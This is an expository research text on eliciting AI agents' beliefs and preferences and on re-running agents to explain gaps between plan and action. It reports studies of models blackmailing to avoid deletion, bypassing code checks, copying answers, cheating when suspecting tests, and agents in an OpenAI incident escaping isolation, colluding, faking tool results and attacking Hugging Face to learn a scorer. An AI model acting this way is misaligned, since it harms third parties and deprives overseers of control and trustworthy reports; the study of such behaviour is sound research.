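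The agent's preferences may also depend on the patient. Suppose a model sincerely underestimates how much age raises the risk, and is readier to diagnose older patients because it treats a missed disease as worse for them. Among patients with the same reported risk, the older ones will be ill more often and diagnosed more often. The model's action will then carry information about illness that the reported risk does not, even though the model reported exactly what it believed. Yamin and colleagues rule this out by requiring utility to depend only on the action and the true state, since otherwise any behaviour could be explained by some utility function. This requirement is a serious restriction for someone trying to learn an agent's preferences.

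An agent can pass these tests without being honest. A model that always reported half the probability it believed would satisfy both conditions, because halving loses no information and keeps the order the same. Suppose it diagnoses the disease whenever it believes the probability is above 50 per cent, and so reports more than 25 per cent. An observer who trusted its reports would conclude that it considers a missed disease three times as bad as a false alarm, since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1, when it actually considers them equally bad. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated agent. Comparing the reports with the patients' true conditions might show that the reports were too low, but not whether the model was lying or mistaken.

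The models in these experiments date from 2025, and newer ones seem to do better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat a belief as a hidden quantity that each answer reflects imperfectly. (Wilder also worked on the earlier test.) They took 500 cases from each of three areas and asked for 16 outputs on every case. The areas were screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions differed only in wording, so a model should act at the same level of risk whether the instructions set a threshold of 33 per cent, describe a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer a bet at two to one.

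For the most capable models, a single number per case, the belief inferred from some of a model's answers, predicted its other answers well. This number put cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Less capable models were much harder to predict, and their answers depended more on the wording. Once the inferred belief was known, the capable models' actions usually added little information about the truth.

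Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs change noticeably as it reasons. So if one copy of an agent states a probability immediately and another copy reasons before acting, the first may report a different belief from the one the second reaches.

### Asking a model what it cares about

If a report passes these tests, we can combine it with the agent's choices to estimate what the agent prefers. A model that diagnoses a disease once it reports a risk of at least 20 per cent acts as if a missed case were four times as bad as a false alarm, because the expected harms of the two errors are equal at that risk (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated such ratios for the same models and kinds of medical task. They then asked the models to state the ratios themselves, both in general and for particular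 patients.

All the models described their own trade-offs poorly and had trouble adopting a different one when instructed to. A model's choices are therefore a better guide to how it weighs errors than its own description. The estimates still depend on the reported probabilities, so an error like the halving in the earlier example would directly affect the ratio.

### General principles and particular cases

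A model's stated preferences can differ from its revealed preferences, which are inferred from its choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the two in GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and worded each one in ten ways. They then described specific situations and counted how often the model chose the option that matched the principle. If a model endorses a principle in eight wordings out of ten but follows it in four situations out of ten, the deviation is $|0.4-0.8|=0.4$.

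The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini. Claude gave neutral answers to the general questions 84 per cent of the time on average, so Gu and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

They also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. It averaged 0.70 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini, and they concluded that GPT's internal principles shift more with context. The figures don't support this, because both measures come from the same answers and neither measures anything inside the model. The divergence gives more weight to changes away from near-unanimous answers than to changes toward them. With natural logarithms, a fall from 0.9 to 0.5 counts as 0.51, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 counts as 0.37.

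Some of the deviations are not contradictions either. As with the survey of vocational courses, a gap can come from asking two different questions. In its general answer, GPT-4.1 accepted sacrificing one person to save five. It would make a driverless car swerve to hit one pedestrian instead of five, but not to hit two, a case its general answer did not cover. Another general question was whether *people* care more about looks than money in a partner, while in the matching situation the model had to choose a partner while playing "Peter" or "Kate". A model can consistently hold a view about people in general and choose differently when it plays Kate.

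It is fairer to compare the two versions of the dating question with each other. Answering as Peter, GPT-4.1 chose the better-looking partner, and answering as Kate, it chose the richer one, although the descriptions differed only in gender. When Gu and colleagues asked for an explanation, the model's answer was about compatibility and didn't mention gender.

### Letting a model decline to choose

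A model with no preference between two options will still name one if the question forces it to. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied how this affects the measured gap between stated and revealed preferences in 24 models. To measure stated preferences, they asked which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, should take priority, using every pair from a set of 16 values. To measure revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which the model plays an AI system choosing between two actions. Each action supports certain values, and choosing it counts as a win for those values.

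In the forced format, the model had to pick a side. In the expanded format, it could also answer that the two sides were equal or that it depended, and the researchers dropped those answers before ranking the values. They then compared each model's rankings from the two formats using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
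|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Expanded | Forced | Markedly higher overall; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Expanded | Expanded | Near zero or negative for many models |

The same model can therefore seem to ignore its stated values or largely follow them, depending on which answers it was allowed to give. When models could abstain from the questions about values, they did so between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. In the forced format, something else has to settle those comparisons, perhaps the wording or the order of the options, and this adds noise to the ranking. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal the problem, because Mahajan and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so even an indifferent model would appear to have a consistent preference.

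The correlation drops to near zero in the last row for a different reason. Many models abstained in so many dilemmas that too few choices were left to rank 16 values, so the drop is weak evidence that the models act against what they say.

The format also affects comparisons between models. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, more capable ones acted more in line with their stated values when only the questions about values allowed abstention (correlation 0.58). When both parts forced a choice, capability had no clear relationship with how closely models followed their stated values.

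Mahajan and colleagues tried to close the gap by putting each model's own ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. This rarely helped and often made the choices match the ranking less well, as it consistently did for the Claude models. The reminder should have helped if the models had only lost track of their stated values. But a strict order of 16 values is hard to apply to a dilemma, so some models may have tried to follow the ranking and failed.

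### Making models do what they choose

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that Gu and colleagues' "revealed" choices were hypothetical, because nothing happens to a model that gives the wrong answer about a driverless car. They instead required twenty models from ten companies to perform the tasks the models chose. They define a preference only as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, which leaves open whether models feel anything.

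- In one experiment, models chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. Three kinds of task were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and three were creative, such as writing crossword clues. Each model made 150 choices for each kind.
- In another, they chose which of two questions to answer. There were 900 pairs drawn from 200 questions, of which 180 came from the website Quora. The other 20 were "leisure" questions, designed to elicit the kind of text that models produce when they can write whatever they like.
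- In the last, they chose between professional tasks in different sectors, such as real estate and technical services, in 720 pairs. The researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to save money, but the models had no way of knowing this when they chose.

For outputs of the same length, models chose the short version more often when the task was tedious. This difference grew with capability, clearly among models that always reason before answering (a correlation of 0.83) and less certainly among those that don't (0.58). Nearly all the models liked the leisure questions best. The most popular category would typically win 97 per cent of direct contests with the least popular. Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, which would be hard to discover by asking them whether they are honest.

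The leisure result may instead reflect the models' response to writing style, since a language model wrote all the leisure questions and people wrote the others. It is also unclear how much it matters that a model must do the task it chooses. This requirement gives the model a reason to choose carefully only if it cares which task it does. A researcher could measure the requirement's effect by offering the same pairs of tasks twice, once with the requirement and once without it.

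The order of the options had a large effect. Llama 3.3 70B would pick the first of two equally attractive professional tasks by odds of about 257 to 1. On average, the bias towards one position was equivalent to odds of 11 to 1 for models that answered without reasoning, and less than 2 to 1 for those that reasoned. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and removed its effect from their rankings.

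Position bias can also make preferences look incoherent. More capable models made circular choices less often. An example of a circular choice is preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But when Wang and colleagues excluded the models with the strongest position bias, the relationship between capability and circular choices weakened for the Quora questions and was no longer distinguishable from chance for the professional tasks.

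### Rules for eliciting an agent's reports

A researcher who wants to know whether Beth's booking agent changed its mind about checking her calendar can avoid many of these problems when collecting its reports.

- Ask in a separate conversation. Gu and colleagues warn that a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already said in the same chat, which would hide a gap. Since beliefs change during reasoning, let the copy that reports reason for as long as the copy that acts.
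- Vary the format. Reword the question, swap the order of the options, and ask for both a probability and a choice. If the agent says it would check the calendar 90 per cent of the time when that option comes first but 30 per cent when it comes second, the average of 60 per cent doesn't describe a settled plan.
- Allow the agent to abstain, and record how often it does. Yamin and colleagues asked their models whether they could make a diagnosis, then what they would decide if they had to. A researcher who asks about plans in the same way learns both the forced choice and whether the agent had much of a preference.
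- Make the choice consequential. Let the agent act in a working copy of the booking system, where it really has to carry out the check or make the payment, instead of asking what it would do in a story about a gym.
- Test the reports before using them to explain a gap. Set up several hundred bookings, some with a clash in the calendar, and collect the agent's reported chance of a clash for each. Among bookings with the same reported chance, clashes should be equally common whether or not the agent decided to check. As the reported chance rises, it should check more often.

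## Re-running an AI agent to find the cause of a departure

A researcher can save everything an AI agent had read before some step, change or remove one line, and run the agent again from there. If the agent skips a check in 60 of 100 runs with the line and in 20 of 100 without it, the line caused much of the skipping. A researcher can't repeat a person's situation this way, so he has to compare her with other people or with herself in other weeks.

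*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls this kind of work model forensics. Investigators try to find out whether a model that did something harmful knew it was going against the user's wishes or caused the harm without realising. We can use the same methods on a harmless gap between a plan and an action.

### What to save

To re-run an agent, a researcher needs the same model, the full history of messages and tool results, and a copy of the files as they stood at each step. Even then, the researcher may not be able to recreate the original run if the agent used a live website, because the site may have changed. The post suggests having a language model imitate the site's replies, but an agent may notice that they are odd.

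A researcher who wants to explain a particular departure should start from the log itself rather than write new tasks that resemble the original, because an agent's behaviour in similar tasks can be a poor guide to its behaviour in the original. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how nine models behaved in nine sets of tests, on behaviours such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects and lying under pressure. They then put the models in newly generated scenarios based on descriptions of the same situations. The correlation between a model's behaviour in the new scenarios and in the originals averaged only 0.14, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. It was higher, at 0.56, for one set of tests on harmful behaviour by agents.

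### Six re-runs

Suppose a coding agent writes a plan that includes running all of a project's tests, then submits its work without running them. The six-step procedure below is a proposal for finding out why. Researchers have tried most of its steps separately and for other purposes, but using all six to separate the possible causes of a single gap between plan and action is new.

| Re-run | What it tests | Support |
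|---|---|---|
| Ask for the plan many times, and repeat the action many times from the same history | Chance | Common practice |
| Ask for the plan again, supplying what the agent learned later | Belief-driven revision | Proposed, on the model of contingent plans |
| Remove that information just before the agent acts | Belief-driven revision | Published for other behaviour |
| Restate the plan just before the agent acts | Execution failure | Published |
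| Change the payoffs, giving the agent the same information when it plans and when it acts | Preference-driven deviation | Published for actions, proposed for plans |
| Ask a separate copy how often it will carry out the plan | Misprediction | Published as a test of self-knowledge, proposed for explaining gaps |

Finding the cause of a departure must start with repeating the run. Oota and colleagues changed one factor at a time and repeated every condition three times. Three repetitions can show whether an average over many tasks is stable, but they are too few to estimate reliably how often an agent departs from one particular plan. With 100 runs, a rate near one half has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

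A model may take information supplied in advance as a hint about what it should do. In one forensics experiment, DeepSeek-R1 had access to documents describing what would follow if it scored too well on a test, and it often interpreted them as an instruction to score badly. A coding agent that reads "the tests are slow" may likewise suppose that someone wants it to skip them. The researcher could check for this by adding that the user has no preference either way.

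Removing one line from the input can greatly change an agent's behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a study by Hopman and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86 per cent of runs when it faced deletion. The rate fell to 18 per cent after the researchers removed an instruction to consider what the model's situation meant for its goals. A researcher can remove news in the same way as an instruction, but also has to remove every later mention of it, or the transcript will show the agent referring to a message it never received.

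Software-repair agents did better when their plans were repeated, which is part of the published evidence for reminders. The forensics investigators also tried a self-check. They asked the model Kimi K2 Thinking to write a prompt that would make an older model generally better at mathematics, and gave it some practice problems. Kimi often copied the answers to those problems into the prompt. It stopped when the software made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The investigators attribute the copying to poor judgement, not to a wish to cheat. But being asked about cheating every turn could also make a model think that someone is checking. A researcher could rule this out by asking about something irrelevant, such as formatting, just as often.

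### A constructed example

The following numbers are invented. Each row comes from 100 runs of the coding agent.

| Condition | Runs in which the agent plans to run all the tests, or does so |
|---|---|
| Plans, knowing nothing about the tests' speed | 92 |
| Plans, after being told that the tests are slow | 88 |
| Acts, after finding out that the tests are slow and being reminded of its plan | 55 |
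| Acts, after finding out that the tests are slow, with no reminder | 40 |

The gap is 52 points. The news that the tests are slow accounts for 4 of them, because the plan changes by that much when the agent has the news in advance. Forgetting accounts for the 15 points that the reminder recovers. The remaining 33 points are the difference between what the agent plans when it knows the tests are slow and what it does when it knows this and remembers the plan. They could be due to misprediction, preference or both.

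With 100 runs per condition, the 95 per cent margins of error are about 8 points for the 4-point difference, 14 for the 15-point difference and 12 for the 33-point difference. The 4-point difference is smaller than its margin, so the news may have had no effect on the plan. With 1,000 runs per condition, the margins would shrink to about 3, 4 and 4 points.

The 15-point estimate for forgetting could also be too low or too high. The agent may lose track of its plan again after the reminder, in which case forgetting explains more than 15 points. Or the reminder may work as a new instruction, as with the software-repair agents, which would make the estimate too high. To measure this second effect, the researcher could insert the same sentence in runs where the agent never made a plan. If the rate rises there too, part of the reminder's effect is unrelated to memory.

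### Why the order of the steps matters

The researcher can also estimate the effect of the news by removing it at the moment of action. Suppose the agent runs all the tests in 60 of 100 runs without the news, and in 65 of 100 when it also gets a reminder. He can now divide the same 52 points in several ways.

| Steps | Information | Forgetting | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the news to the planning agent, and remind the acting agent | 4 | 15 | 33 |
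| Remind the acting agent, then remove the news | 10 | 15 | 27 |
| Remove the news, then remind the acting agent | 20 | 5 | 27 |

Forgetting seems to matter three times as much in the second row as in the third because, in some runs, either change alone is enough to make the agent run the tests, and the effect is attributed to whichever change the researcher makes first. Averaging the two orders gives 15 points to information and 10 to forgetting, but this is only a convention for dividing the overlap. Publishing the rate for each condition is more informative.

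The remainder also depends on whether the agent has the news both when it plans and when it acts, or at neither point. Both comparisons are fair, because in each the agent plans and acts with the same information. A researcher who wants to know whether the agent's preferences shifted in the situation that actually arose should use the 33 points, because the tests were slow and the agent knew it.

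Slow tests make the agent only 4 points less likely to plan to run them, but 10 points less likely to actually run them, even with a reminder. If the agent had simply learned something relevant, we would expect that information to affect the plan and the action about equally.

### Changing the payoffs

To find the cause of the 33-point gap, the researcher can vary how long the tests take, tell the agent the exact duration both when it plans and when it acts, and remind it of its plan. When the agent plans, he requires it to say whether it will run all the tests. A language model does nothing while a test runs, so he should make waiting matter, for example by deducting the time spent waiting from a time limit.

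Suppose he gets these results, again invented:

| Time the tests take | Chooses to run them all when planning | Runs them all when acting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 96 | 85 |
| 20 minutes | 88 | 55 |
| 24 minutes | 85 | 50 |
| 60 minutes | 50 | 15 |

The planning copies split evenly over whether to run the tests when the tests take 60 minutes, and the acting copies split evenly when the tests take 24. If the agent weighs the benefit of testing against the wait, the benefit is worth a 60-minute wait to it when it plans and a 24-minute wait when it acts. The ratio of 24 to 60, which is 0.4, plays the same role as $\beta$. It is like the ratio of Gina's prices for data entry, but with minutes instead of dollars, and it relies on a similar assumption, that each minute is equally burdensome to the agent.

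Other results would point to other explanations. If the planning copies dropped from 88 to 55 per cent when told "20 minutes" instead of "slow", they would have underestimated the wait, and the remainder would be misprediction. If the acting copies ran the tests about 55 per cent of the time even when the tests took five seconds, the wait could not be what puts them off, and the researcher should look for a habit from training or a difficulty with the testing software. He could check for the latter by letting the agent start all the tests with a single command.

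The forensics investigators used a similar method on actions. They gave Kimi K2 Thinking a small job that ended with saving its changes to a software library. Saving required the library to pass an automatic check, but its existing code had a great many errors. In 13 per cent of runs, Kimi disobeyed its instructions and bypassed the check, and it often remarked in its reasoning that fixing the errors would be a lot of work. It bypassed the check less often as the investigators reduced the number of errors. To test whether Kimi had mistakenly thought it should leave the errors alone, they described the situation in the third person and asked what to do. It never recommended leaving them.

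The researchers concluded that Kimi was being lazy. There is good evidence that the amount of work affected its behaviour, but reducing the number of errors also makes the job easier to complete. An agent that tends to get lost in long repairs could show the same pattern. Keeping the errors the same while changing how much depends on fixing them would help to distinguish reluctance from inability.

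### What models can forecast about themselves

If the coding agent could accurately predict how often it would run the tests, the researcher could tell whether it had foreseen the 33-point difference. *Strangers to Themselves* suggests that today's models have little knowledge of this kind. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict how often it would behave in a certain way in each of many situations, such as how often it would abandon a correct answer in different academic subjects. They then asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the average correlations between these answers and the model's measured behaviour.

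| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Asking models about themselves therefore did not improve their predictions of their own behaviour. Averaging the other models' self-reports predicted a model's behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.35, and averaging the other models' actual behaviour gave 0.53. Even a record of a model's own past behaviour helped that model less (0.19) than it helped an outside model given the same record (0.28). The largest models' answers seemed to reflect more knowledge of AI assistants in general, but not of themselves in particular.

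The results behind these averages vary by type of test. On tests of factual knowledge, models find the same subjects hard, so self-knowledge can add almost nothing to their predictions. Models differ much more in how they follow policies when working as agents. In both sets of policy-following tests, models that saw the test items predicted better when asked about themselves (correlations of 0.11 and 0.22) than about agents in general (−0.09 and 0.02). All four correlations are low, and the models saw only the start of each long task, so this is weak evidence of self-knowledge at best.

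The models also estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. Some denied that they would ever behave that way.

The coding agent's 92 per cent may therefore reflect what it expects a good programmer to do. A quick check is to ask how often a capable coding agent would plan to run all the tests. If the answer is also about 92 per cent, the stated plan is weak evidence about this particular agent, and it would be premature to infer that its preferences changed between planning and acting. A forced choice that will be carried out is better evidence, because the agent is then deciding what will happen instead of describing itself.

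Training a model to forecast its own behaviour better doesn't solve the problem. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, some became better at predicting it, but the training also changed how they behaved. Their predictions therefore partly described their behaviour before the training.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) separates what a model would choose now from what it expects to choose later. The model reads an ethical dilemma and gives the probability that it would take each of two actions. In a separate prompt, it predicts the probabilities it will give after reasoning step by step, and in another it reasons and then answers. Using this method on the coding agent would distinguish a naive planner from a sophisticated one. Suppose the agent gives an 80 per cent chance of running the tests when it answers immediately, but 50 per cent after reasoning.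 A naive planner would have predicted 80 because it did not foresee the change, whereas a sophisticated one would have predicted 50. The agent's preferences need not have changed, though, since it may have worked out a consequence that it had missed.

### When the agent suspects a test

An agent may behave better or worse if it thinks a researcher has invented its situation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Lindner and colleagues found Gemini models that recognised a test for a particular kind of misconduct and then deliberately engaged in it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often thought a test was a puzzle that called for unconventional methods, or a simulation in which its actions had no consequences. The forensics investigators saw Gemini 3.5 Flash cheat often at puzzles, whatever they wrote in the prompt, but it almost stopped cheating when they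 made it play against a human.

An agent's suspicion that it is being evaluated can produce a gap between its plans and actions even if the agent itself doesn't change in between. A bare question like "Would you run all the tests?" looks more like an evaluation than a folder of half-finished code does. If a coding agent gives an ideal answer to the question but works normally in the folder, its plans will look better than its actions, even though it would have made the same choice in both situations if they had seemed equally like evaluations.

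Re-runs can make the agent more likely to suspect a test, because any edit may leave a trace, such as a reply that arrives too fast or a reminder that no user would write. To check for this, the researcher can first replay the log unchanged. If the agent originally skipped the tests in 60 per cent of runs but skips them in only 35 per cent of the replays, something about the replay has affected it, and the other steps can't be trusted yet. The researcher can also ask a separate copy, after each run, how likely it is that the situation was real, and see whether the 33-point remainder persists when he makes the situation more convincing. Comparing the runs in which the agent mentioned a test with those in which it didn't isn't enough, because an agent may suspect a test without mentioning it.

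### Reasoning text and plans written for a reader

Before acting, a model often writes a reason for departing from its plan, such as "the tests would take too long". An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually led to the action. To check this, a researcher can stop the model just before it writes the sentence giving the reason, let it continue many times, and compare how often it takes the action with and without the sentence.

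Sentences that sound decisive in a model's reasoning sometimes have little or no effect on what it does. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on how often models blackmailed anyone. Someone who read only the reasoning could easily have concluded the opposite. These sentences are therefore poor evidence of why the models acted, although self-preservation may still have influenced them, since a motive may operate without the sentence that expresses it.

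Reasoning text is still useful for deciding what to test. A long log has too many combinations of lines to remove each one and re-run the agent, so investigators can start with remarks like Kimi's about the amount of work. The forensics investigators warn that this would become much harder if future models reasoned in a form people couldn't read.

An agent may also write its plan to please whoever will read it. If users like to see "run all the tests" in a plan, training may reward the agent for writing those words even if it doesn't run the tests. The researcher could tell one group of copies that the user will review the plan, and another that software will delete it as soon as the agent has finished. If 92% of the first group plan to run all the tests but only 70% of the second do, at least 22 points of the original gap probably came from writing for an audience. None of the six re-runs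 would reveal this, because the agent might be writing for the same reader in all of them.

### Inferring motive from records alone

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks, when about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them had found a way to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to find out what the agents had done and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

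The instructions required each agent to solve its task in one specified way. This was impossible for perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks, and many agents looked for a way to cheat. They believed an automatic scorer would read the record of their actions to see how they had reached their answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

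The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. To study motives, they had AI agents label the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. A transcript could have several labels.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
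| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the two most common labels, so these counts can't show which reason mattered more. The conclusion about the main motive depends on a further classification, in which about 60 per cent of the agents primarily wanted to understand the scorer and about 30 per cent wanted solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues say they had no time to check the labels carefully, and that these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

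The investigators also had reason to be cautious about the labels because the labelling agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained tool results that the agents had faked, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment. A re-run from a faked record would start from events that didn't happen, so developers should keep logs where agents can't alter them.

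The records are strong evidence that the agents thought a great deal about the scorer, but weaker evidence that the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if they hadn't cared about it. Re-running copies of the agents after correcting their mistaken beliefs about the scorer would have tested this directly. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the agents had reached their answers, and the agents already had a way to produce answers that it would have accepted. If copies that learned this still joined the attack, fooling the scorer can't have been their main reason.

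Wijk and colleagues could not run this test. Most of the agents used an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. The terms of the investigation also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigations of such incidents to cover that question and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

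### Drift from an assigned goal

Some of the agents in the July incident pursued goals that nobody had assigned. Researchers use the term "goal drift" for when an agent gradually stops pursuing its assigned goal over a long task. OpenAI had given each agent one task, and many ran for days. After they found the messages, they took on jobs from other agents, and some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but would give the others information.

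Several of the volunteers believed that they could no longer pass, so they may have offered to help without any change in what they valued, though many agents did write about wanting to help their peers. One volunteer had already seen its answer illegitimately and expected the scorer to disqualify it. It reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that still wanted only to pass its own task would have had nothing to lose by helping. Another agent, which still expected to pass, abandoned a risky experiment shortly before submitting its work because the experiment might have made it fail. These cases fit a change in the agents' beliefs better than a new devotion to the group, though two agents aren't enough to settle the matter. Training may also have contributed, since one researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in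 certain cases.

A researcher with access to the model could separate these explanations by saving the log at several points, say after 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. At each point, the researcher would ask a copy of the agent what it plans to do next and whether it would choose its own success or the group's, then restate the assigned task and let the copy continue. If the copy returns to the task, the agent had probably lost sight of it. If the copy keeps helping the others, the researcher can tell it truthfully that it could still pass. If it then goes back to its task, it was helping because it thought it had no chance of passing. If it still gives up its own chances, and copies from earlier points would not have done so with the same information, its preferences have probably changed along the way.
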